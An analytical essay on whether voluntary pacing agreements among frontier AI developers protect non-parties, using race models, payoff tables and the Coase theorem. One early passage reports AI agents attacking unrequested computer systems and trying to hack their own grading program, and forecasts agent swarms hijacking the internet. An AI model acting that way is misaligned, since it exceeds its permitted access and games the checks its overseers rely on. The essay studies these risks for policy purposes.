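# Whether voluntary agreements among AI developers can limit risks borne by non-parties

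## What would developers agree to, and who bears the risk without a say?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. The four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). What such companies could promise one another, and whom those promises would protect, is now a practical question.

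A voluntary agreement among AI developers is any commitment they make without being legally required to, from a public pledge to a signed contract. "Developer" here means a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, and there are few such companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list six American signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia earns its money mainly from the chips on which the others train their models. Amodei proposes that such companies aim for pacing, which means holding the growth of AI capability to the speed at which safety work advances. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean an end to training or technical progress.

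### What an agreement could restrain

The most direct restraint developers could agree to is slowing the speed of training. Anthropic took such a step alone in November 2026. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. It also committed to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. An agreement would make such steps a common rule, which is attractive because a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to gain on it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself.

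Developers could instead agree to limit what they release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied to Amodei that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Rivals can easily check such a promise, because anyone can see what is on sale. But it has a serious gap, since it doesn't cover what happens inside a company before a product goes on sale. One of Amodei's two reasons for writing was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. A limit on public release would not have prevented this, because it happened during an evaluation.

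Safety spending and testing before release are older proposals. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) suggested that companies agree to invest in safety during development and to meet common standards before release. It described a hypothetical firm that rushes out an image-recognition model without testing it properly in the real world, because it fears a competitor will get to market first. The promise to spend on safety is probably easier to weaken than the promise to meet standards, since developers have wide latitude in what they label safety research. A test shows more clearly whether a developer has kept its promise, provided that someone else chooses the test.

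An agreement could also cap how capable AI becomes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on the capability of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) relative to people. Unlike a rule on training, which governs how fast developers advance, a cap would govern how far they go.

### How firmly it could bind

The weakest form of agreement is a public pledge, such as the White House Accord. The Accord has no legal force, although President Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). A company that breaks a pledge loses some of its reputation and perhaps some goodwill in government, but faces no other automatic consequences.

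A published company policy binds a little more, because it is specific. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, lists the safeguards the company must add as its models reach given thresholds of capability and risk. Employees and journalists can compare the company's conduct with the text. But the company wrote the policy, can change it, and owes its rivals nothing under it.

With a standards body, individual companies no longer set their own rules or check their own compliance. A 2019 OpenAI post pointed to the American nuclear industry, which set up and paid for a private regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident. Something similar may be under consideration in AI. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) carried a report of private discussions about a new safety body but gave little detail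 on what it would do.

A contract is the firmest of the four because a court can order a party that breaks it to pay. But generally only the parties can sue over a breach, and they can agree to overlook it. A contract between competitors to slow down may also be unlawful. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

This ranking is rough, because a contract does little if no party can tell whether another has broken it, and a mere pledge gains force once someone independent can look inside the company. That is why Amodei puts embedded evaluators first among his proposals. These are outside assessors with employee-level access, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with some by November.

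### Who bears the risk

Economists call a loss an external cost when the actor who imposes it on others does not pay for it. A factory that pollutes a river, for example, pays nothing for the fish that a village downstream no longer catches. In principle, the factory and the village could bargain their way to a better result under the conditions stated by the Coase theorem, but only if the village takes part. In an agreement among AI developers, the non-parties are in the village's position. They include anyone who bears the risk without taking part in the agreement, above all the public and future generations.

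A non-party differs from a non-signatory, which is a developer that could join the agreement but has not. Signatories have good reason to worry about a non-signatory that keeps training at full speed while they hold back, because it can take their customers. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in June 2026 when it floated the idea of a coordinated pause. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company said that the leading labs would need to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. A non-signatory therefore has bargaining power that a non-party, such as a nurse whose hospital loses its records to a cyberattack, lacks. Developers can ignore her more easily than they can ignore each other because she cannot speed up AI development, withhold a signature or punish a breach of the agreement.

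The developers do not claim that the decision is theirs alone. OpenAI wrote in a June report, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Outsiders have noticed that the proposals nonetheless come from the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that the man proposing a slower pace runs the company that is currently winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Karpf allows that the concern may be genuine, but the company's commercial interests show why a non-party might want more than the developers' own account of what is safe.

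How much the nurse should worry depends on how much of her loss the developers would also bear, which varies greatly from risk to risk.

Some harm falls mostly on non-parties. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Hospitals, shops and households would presumably bear most of that. Lawsuits and lost customers would shift some of the loss back to the developer responsible, but a company that considers only its own profit would ignore the rest, and so would five such companies that consider only their combined profit.

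Developers have a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin them too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to advance while safety work moves forward at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm's capability outruns safety, both firms face a hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes given that it has not struck yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so if the hazard is high enough, they hold back out of self-interest instead of racing at full speed. This protects the public too, but only partly, because a company worth a trillion dollars cannot lose more than that, whatever the disaster costs everybody else. Fudenberg and Koh deliberately leave those wider losses out of the firms' calculations, and they note that firms that cared about them would find it easier to keep holding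 back.

People not yet born could also be harmed. They buy nothing from the developers, hold no shares, and cannot vote or sue. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote of preserving "humanity's control over its own future". If people lost that control gradually, over decades, later generations would live with the result longest, and the loss might not affect any developer's profits while its present managers are still working. Human extinction would destroy the companies, kill the public and prevent later generations from existing, but the developers' own losses would be a small part of the total.

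### Some terms from game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. For example, where everyone else drives on the right, nobody gains by switching to the left. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so a game can have several, and some may be much better than others. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of hazard. Two firms in the racing equilibrium might then need little more than a credible conversation to move to pacing.

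Writers on AI often use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why companies race. In it, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves five; if only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Whatever the other does, each suspect serves less time by confessing, so both confess and serve five years instead of one. A pact of silence would benefit both suspects, but the dilemma considers only their prison terms and leaves out the people they robbed.

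A discount factor is the number between zero and one by which a player multiplies a payoff that arrives one period later. At 0.9 a year, $100 next year counts as $90 today, and $100 in fifty years counts as about 50 cents. The discount factor determines how much a developer cares about losing its rivals' cooperation next year. It also shrinks harms to later generations almost to nothing if anyone applies a company's discount factor to them.

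An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it even though no court or state compels it to. A 2019 OpenAI post gives the example of a maker of USB connectors, which has little to gain by departing from the USB standard because its plugs would then fit hardly anything. An agreement to slow down is harder to sustain, since a developer gains by secretly speeding up, but the prospect of its rivals' response can deter it. For example, if a developer defects, meaning it breaks the agreement while the others keep it, it might get a single gain of 10 and then a loss of 3 in every later year, once the others have gone back to racing. Those later losses are worth 27 today at a discount factor of 0.9, so the developer keeps the agreement, but only 3 at a discount factor of 0.5, so it defects.

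### The two distances

In the racing outcome, each developer picks the speed that is best for itself, given the others' speeds. The joint optimum is the common course that maximises the developers' combined payoff, ignoring everyone else's gains and losses. The social optimum is the course that is best when everyone's gains and losses count, including those of non-parties.

Suppose that developers racing each other each release a new model every three months. If they could make a binding agreement, they would choose five months, because a slower schedule would spare them accidents that hurt them all. The best interval for everyone, including people outside the agreement, would be nine months. If every developer fully complied, the agreement would therefore add two of the six months needed.

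The two main questions are whether an agreement can move developers from the racing outcome to their joint optimum, and how far that joint optimum is from the social optimum. Most of the practical advice on cooperation addresses the first. OpenAI's 2019 post named five conditions that make cooperation on safety easier: trust between companies, a shared gain from safe development, little exposure to a rival's breach, little advantage from committing one, and a shared loss when things go wrong. All five concern the companies' own gains and losses. Improving them would bring developers closer to their joint optimum of five months, but would give them no reason to go on to the social optimum of nine.

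The socially optimal pace is not necessarily slower than the pace that is jointly best for developers. Non-parties benefit from AI as well as being harmed by it, and delay can also harm people. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Developers might also want to slow down for a bad reason, such as avoiding the expense of competing, and their joint optimum could then be slower than what is best for everyone. This becomes less likely as the harm to non-parties from moving fast increases.

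## Why would developers race when all of them would prefer to go slower?

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide at the start of a year whether to race or go slower. If both go slower, each earns 45 and the chance of a catastrophe that year is 2%. If both race, each earns 50, but the chance rises to 20%. If only one races, it takes customers from the other and earns 75, while the other earns 20, and the chance is 12%. A catastrophe wipes out both developers' profits.

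A developer's expected profit is its profit if no catastrophe happens, multiplied by the chance that none happens. If both developers show restraint, each expects 45 × 0.98 = 44.1, and if both race, each expects 50 × 0.80 = 40. If only one races, it expects 75 × 0.88 = 66 and its restrained rival expects 20 × 0.88 = 17.6. The table lists A's expected profit first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
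| A restrains | 44.1, 44.1 | 17.6, 66 |
| A races | 66, 17.6 | 40, 40 |

If B restrains, A does better by racing (66 against 44.1). If B races, A still does better by racing (40 against 17.6). B reasons the same way, so both race and each earns 40, when each would have earned 44.1 if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it, because each gains 21.9 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

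When A breaks such a promise, B's expected profit falls by 26.5, from 44.1 to 17.6. Lost customers account for 24.5 of that and the added danger for only 2. A ignores both harms when it decides to race. The danger is the only reason the two would agree to restrain. Without it, each would earn 50 if both raced and 45 if both restrained, so both would prefer to race.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

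Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so taking more precautions lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

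A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is easiest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). As more teams join, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose from making its own AI riskier, and safety falls.

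Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

Information increases the risk because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut safety to stay ahead. However, adding teams reduces the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because only weak teams gamble and they seldom win against many rivals.

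An agreement could still include checks on compliance despite the finding about information, because the harmful knowledge in the model is how capable a rival is. An outside evaluator could confirm that a developer kept to an agreed level of safety without telling its competitors how capable its AI systems are.

### What a month of delay is worth

The Oxford model doesn't represent time, so it can't show how much sooner racing developers would finish. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate this. Gan's model follows several developers through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

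Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower developer is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. But a faster developer makes money sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, roughly market leadership. If any developer causes a catastrophe, all of them lose what they stood to gain.

Each developer has to judge whether one more month of delay removes enough danger to be worth the wait. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly hazard added up over time. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which corresponds to about an 11% probability of catastrophe. A developer accepts an extra month if the cumulative hazard it removes, V, is above a hurdle that depends on who is deciding.

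If a common rule slows every developer equally, none of them falls behind the others. A month's delay only makes the payoff arrive later, which lowers its value by the discount rate r, or 0.25%. The developers together therefore accept the delay if V is at least r.

Now let each of N developers decide alone, and suppose for now that speed doesn't affect who wins the prize. One developer's delay removes only V/N of the hazard, because its models cause 1/N of the total. All N developers benefit from that reduction, but the one that waits counts only its own benefit. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The developer accepts a one-month delay if V/N is at least r, which means V must be at least Nr, or 0.75% with three developers.

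The prize raises the hurdle much further. In Gan's calibration, a developer that is a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are tied. The parameter κ, set at 0.075, measures this sensitivity to a head start. Starting from a tie, a one-month lead adds about 1.7 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning. Because the prize makes up half of the industry's final value (π = 0.5), those points are worth 2.5% of what the developer expects to earn. With N developers, this percentage is κ(N−1)π/N.

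Adding the 0.25% for waiting brings the total loss from the month's delay to 2.75%. Since the developer counts only a third of V, it waits only if V is at least three times that loss, or about 8.3%. The formula for the racing hurdle is Nr + κ(N−1)π.

| Who decides | Hurdle for one more month | Value | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all three developers | r | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |
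| Each developer alone, speed wins no prize | Nr | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer alone, speed helps win the prize | Nr + κ(N−1)π | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |

How much of the extra risk in the table comes from the prize depends on which of the two forces is removed first. If the prize stops depending on speed, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to its level under the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, so that each developer counts all the hazard it adds but still competes for the prize, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and the prize accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The prize's average share over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard in effect gives triple weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

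Gan states that these inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then picks the value of κ that makes them choose to do so. The 8.3% therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be for developers to race that hard despite that much danger, and is not evidence that the prize is large.

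These results depend heavily on the inputs. If a head start counted half as much, racing would take 29 months and carry a 49% risk. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the gap would drop to 44%, and the hazard externality would be the larger factor. If that risk were below about 12%, developers would exceed the assumed speed even without a prize.

The 69-month figure deserves particular caution. Under the common rule, developers put just 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, which is close to stopping. They can do this in the model because they lose only 3% a year by waiting and no foreign rival overtakes them. The model also leaves out what they earn from customers in the meantime. Including those earnings could push the result in either direction, because slower research frees computing power to serve customers but leaves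 them with weaker models. When Gan limits the common delay to 12 months, the risk falls only to 47%.

Another of Gan's results helps show how the two forces work. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would advance together. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would add to a danger which that developer bore in full. In the model, developers then slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. Real publication would fall well short of this because companies publish late, keep some research private, and would also be giving their findings to foreign competitors.

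### More developers, and races at a loss

The number of developers matters in all of these models. In Gan's calibration, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. In it, firms compete to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed.

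The two models agree less than they appear to. In Gan's model, each additional developer brings its own computing power. In one version, where each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard, individual developers can slow down as others join. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, but only because more developers are adding hazard.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda gives the reason in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if another firm causes it, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. The effect of extra resources also depends on the critical number.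 They always speed up the race, but in a market with few firms they can make it safer, because a firm with more to spend can also do more safety work.

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a catastrophe can have no effect on the decision to deploy AGI first. Suppose that whoever deploys first has a 70% chance of gaining 100 and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 300. The first to deploy has an expected value of 70 − 90 = −20. The other player gets no prize but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so its expected value is −90. Going first is better by 70. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the expected values would be −830 and −900, and going first would still be better by 70. Both players would prefer that nobody deployed, but each tries to deploy first if it believes the other is about to.

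Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that a worse catastrophe enlarges it. Two remedies follow from the structure of the problem. One is to hold only the developer that deploys liable, because a cost that the other player doesn't share does not cancel out. The other is to share the prize, which shrinks the advantage of 70.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the danger is the same whether or not a developer joins the race. This is plausible if one rival is certain to deploy a dangerous system regardless, but less so if a second racer adds to the danger. In the first table of this section, for example, the chance of catastrophe rises from 12% with one racer to 20% with two. In that case, a large enough catastrophe would give the second developer a reason to hold back.

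### Would trust be enough?

Developers might show more restraint than this account suggests if they could rely on each other. In an assurance game, each player restrains itself if it trusts the others to do the same. The game is also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who settle for a rabbit if they doubt their companions.

The earlier example becomes an assurance game if the people who run the two developers care about the catastrophe itself and count it as a loss of 250 on top of the lost profit. Each entry in the first table then falls by 250 times the chance of catastrophe.

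| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 39.1, 39.1 | −12.4, 36 |
| A races | 36, −12.4 | −10, −10 |

If B restrains, A now prefers to restrain as well (39.1 against 36). If B races, A still prefers to race (−10 against −12.4). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, even though both developers make a loss when they race. A should restrain if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do so. In the first table, trust doesn't help because a developer that is certain its rival will restrain still earns most by racing. The result depends on the figure of 250. Below 219 the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and above 280 each developer restrains whatever the other does.

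Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, lean towards this more hopeful view. They describe cooperation as developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too, and they put trust first among the conditions that make it easier. A standard definition of a collective action problem says that each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, but they change this to "given what we expect others will do". If developers race because of what they expect others to do, changing those expectations could stop the race. The paper is not consistent on this point, because it also describes a race to the bottom on safety as having a single equilibrium, which is true of the prisoner's dilemma but not of an assurance game.

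In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give an exact condition that distinguishes the two games. They model two countries, but the same logic applies to companies. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If neither does, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one does, the other's chance falls to x. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains an expected (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the loss is larger, it is what they call a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as the table above.

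For example, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, which is worth 24 (30% of the difference between A and B). Mutual restraint is therefore stable only if the shared cost is above 24.

Even if the cost c is very high, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model, because once one country accelerates, the other bears it whatever it does. Tan describes the same cancellation and points out that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, while *Strategic Preemption* studies a race already under way, where each side assumes the other will accelerate. The two results are compatible. Fear of a shared catastrophe may be enough to prevent a race but do little to end one, unless the parties can change course together and each can see that the other has done so.

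The worse the players think a catastrophe would be, the less likely it has to be before racing stops being worthwhile. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a pause by both sides, worth zero, with building superintelligence alone. Building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe passes 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good. The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both publicly put the probability at 10% or more, and concludes that a pause is feasible given the developers' own views.

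That conclusion depends on the nine-to-one ratio, which is doubtful for a company that considers only its profits, because winning may be worth several times everything the company has to lose. The ratio makes more sense for a chief executive who also wants to avoid dying. But one reader of the essay objected that even then, someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as their chance to live more or less forever instead of dying.

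Whether developers face a dilemma or a problem of trust therefore depends on facts that nobody has measured well, including the value of a head start. Askell and colleagues concede that this value may be small, since companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and often outperform it. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases. If latecomers to AI can catch up easily, developers have little to gain from breaking an agreement and might need little more than trust to keep it.

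Whether developers race also depends on how much of the harm from a catastrophe they would bear themselves. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from getting to market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They find it most plausible that regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear the consequences of their failures. AI developers face weaker pressure from all three, which makes them more likely to race even when all of them would prefer to go slower.

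Developers' public statements don't reliably show which game they are in. In both tables, each developer prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so we would expect companies in either game to call for everyone to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita similarly says in the University of Chicago article that a firm may support industry-wide rules because they relieve the pressure on it.

A developer's behavior when it has good reason to expect its rivals to hold back would be more revealing, because only in the prisoner's dilemma would it then speed up. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model by at least six weeks is harder to interpret. Racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both tables, so a company that waits alone may expect others to follow, or may not lose much in six weeks.

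## Whose losses would a perfectly kept agreement count?

Suppose A and B, the two developers in the earlier example, agree to show restraint and both do. Each then expects to earn 44.1 instead of the 40 it would earn in a race, and the chance of a catastrophe that year falls from 20% to 2%. But the example has so far left out everyone else.

Non-parties have far more to lose than the developers. Suppose non-parties would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, while the two developers never earn more than 100 between them. Suppose also that the developers have a third option, which is to stop development until their systems pass a set of safety tests. Waiting lowers each developer's profit to 40 and the chance of a catastrophe to 0.1%.

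| What both developers do | Chance of catastrophe | Developers' combined expected profit | Non-parties' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 80 | 2,000 | −1,920 |
| Restrain | 2% | 88.2 | 200 | −111.8 |
| Stop until tests are passed | 0.1% | 79.92 | 10 | 69.92 |

The agreement to restrain cuts non-parties' expected loss by 1,800, even though nobody negotiated for them. That is about 90% of the reduction that stopping, the safest option, would achieve. The developers won't stop because doing so would lower their combined expected profit by 8.28, although it would reduce non-parties' expected loss by another 190. Restraint is therefore the developers' joint optimum, but A and B would not reach the social optimum, which is stopping, even if they kept their agreement perfectly.

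The figure of 10,000 is invented, but the result holds for much lower figures. Stopping is better overall whenever non-parties would lose more than about 436 in a catastrophe, which is roughly five times what the developers earn together under restraint. The remaining danger also accumulates, so a 2% chance of catastrophe each year amounts to an 18% chance over ten years, compared with 1% if the yearly chance is 0.1%.

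### Why don't non-parties pay for more caution?

Non-parties would gain 190 if the developers stopped, and the developers would need only 8.28 in compensation. If non-parties paid them 50, for example, both sides would be better off. Coase (1960) showed in *The Problem of Social Cost* that such bargains can deal with external costs without a tax or regulation.

His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm and destroy crops. Adding a third steer to the herd raises the damage from $3 a year to $6. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 a year. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to give up the third steer, and he loses that money if he keeps it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more to him than the extra damage it does, so the law affects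 who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

This result became known as the Coase theorem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, states a version he considers valid: if people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will use resources efficiently no matter who held the rights at the start. Medema adds that Coase never meant this to describe the real world and spent about two-thirds of his article on other matters, mainly the costs of coordination. Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption" and wrote that nobody can trade rights until the law has settled who holds them.

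A and B come fairly close to meeting these conditions with each other, because there are only two of them and each knows what it could offer. Non-parties are much further from meeting them.

One problem is that so many people bear the risk. Suppose one unit in the example is $1 billion. The developers would then want $8.28 billion to stop, about a dollar for each person on Earth, and each person would avoid an expected loss averaging about $24. Almost everyone should be willing to pay a dollar for that. But somebody would have to reach eight billion people, explain the danger, agree on terms, collect the money and check that the developers had really stopped. Coase lists much the same tasks as the costs of making any bargain. People who refused to pay would also be just as safe as people who paid, so many would leave the paying to others.

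Coase discusses a similar case, a factory whose smoke affects a vast number of people. He thought government regulation could well do better than bargaining there, but warned that regulation has its own costs and that doing nothing is sometimes best.

It is also unclear who would have to pay whom. Courts regularly award damages for harm that has already happened, but someone who faces a 2% chance of harm next year usually has a much weaker claim. Probably no legal system gives the public a clear right to refuse such a risk.

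Between two neighbours, the law could settle this question either way, but with billions of people both answers cause trouble. If developers have the right to create the risk, the public must raise the money for a deal, which fails because too few people contribute. If each person has the right to refuse the risk, developers need everyone's consent, and a single person could block even the option with a 0.1% risk or demand a fortune for agreeing to it.

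Who holds the right matters for another reason. Medema's theorem guarantees the same outcome under either rule only if, among other things, people's wealth does not limit how strongly they can express what they value. A poor farmer may value her safety as much as anyone, but she could offer developers almost nothing for it. If she held the right instead, they would have to pay what she asked.

People who are not yet born can't bargain, so someone alive today would have to do it for them and would need a reason to.

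### When a catastrophe spares the developers

The agreement protected non-parties in the example only because the developers feared for their own profits. Suppose a catastrophe leaves those profits untouched, which could happen if hijacked AI systems shut down hospitals while customers kept paying for their subscriptions. The developers then earn 100 together by racing, 90 by restraining and 80 by stopping. Racing now maximizes their joint profits and is also what each would choose alone. They therefore have no reason to agree to restrain or stop, and non-parties still face an expected loss of 2,000.

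A catastrophe that hurts the developers only moderately has the same effect. In the example, they prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race only if a catastrophe would destroy more than about 55% of their profits. If it would destroy half, they race, even though non-parties would lose 10,000.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that share the risk of a disaster has a similar cut-off. By their formulas, two evenly matched firms gain more from permanently pacing themselves, which means keeping capability level with safety research, than from permanently racing only if the hazard from racing is at least as large as the extra profit growth it brings. Suppose profits grow by 8% a year when both firms race and by 4% when both pace. If racing carries a constant hazard of 3% a year, the firms do better together by racing, although that hazard adds up to a 45% chance of disaster within twenty years.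 If the hazard is above 4%, they do better by pacing, and keeping an agreement to pace then protects the public completely, because the model assumes no danger as long as capability stays level with safety. Real safety research is unlikely to separate safe from dangerous capability so sharply.

The common rule in Gan's model has the same limitation. It lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, but it is only the best common rule for the developers. Gan acknowledges that this is not the best rule for society, since "consumer surplus and losses outside the labs' stakes" play no part in choosing it. (Consumer surplus is what customers gain from a product beyond the price they pay.)

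We can extend Gan's hurdle for one more month of delay to see how those omissions could change the decision. The developers together accept the month if it removes a cumulative hazard of at least 0.25%, because they lose 0.25% as much from waiting as they would from a catastrophe. If non-parties would lose nine times as much as the developers in a catastrophe and nothing from waiting, then counting both groups' losses makes the month worth accepting for a tenth of that reduction, or 0.025%. But if non-parties would lose more than 0.25% as much from the month's delay as from a catastrophe, they would want to go faster than the developers do.

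The term "social planner" can hide these omissions. Tan compares a race between two players with the choice of a planner who maximises total welfare, but this planner adds up only the two players' payoffs. In the earlier example, where each player loses 300 in a catastrophe, the planner would count a loss of 600 and ignore everyone else's losses. That may be reasonable if the players are countries whose losses include those of their citizens, although it still leaves out people in other countries. If the players are two companies, the planner's choice is only the one that maximises their combined payoff.

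### Could developers go too slowly?

Coase argued that preventing this kind of harm to one party harms the other, as when protecting the farmer's crops harms the rancher. Slowing AI down also harms people, including patients who, like Amodei's father, would have benefited from an earlier cure. Neither these patients nor the people whom a catastrophe would hurt take part in the developers' negotiations.

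The first table left out these lost benefits. If non-parties lost more than 181.72 in benefits because developers stopped for tests, restraint would be better overall than stopping. That threshold is about twice what the developers earn together. The public's total benefits could plausibly exceed it, since a useful technology can be worth much more to its users than to its sellers, but only the benefits lost by waiting count here. Stopping lowers the developers' profits by a ninth compared with restraint. If the public's benefits fell by the same proportion, they would have to be worth about 1,635 a year, or 18 times the developers' profits, for the loss to reach 181.72.

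Delay is harder to justify when the catastrophe is milder. Suppose non-parties would lose 100 instead of 10,000. Moving from a race to mutual restraint then lowers their expected loss by only 18 and raises the developers' combined profit by 8.2. If slower progress deprived the public of benefits worth more than 26.2, the agreement would do more harm than good, but the developers would still want to keep it for the added profit.

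Fudenberg and Koh cite a related concern from Doctorow and Horowitz, critics of the proposals to slow down, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and the profits they make because they face little competition. An agreement among the same firms raises the same concern.

Slower research could leave more computing power for serving customers. In Gan's scenario, developers use 45% of their computing power for this when racing and about 95% under the common rule. Customers would get roughly twice as much computing power but would wait years longer for better models. Gan does not claim that this would leave them better off, because the model contains no prices or demand. Gan refers to work by Jones, by Acemoglu and Lensman, and by Bostrom on the wider balance between growth and risk.

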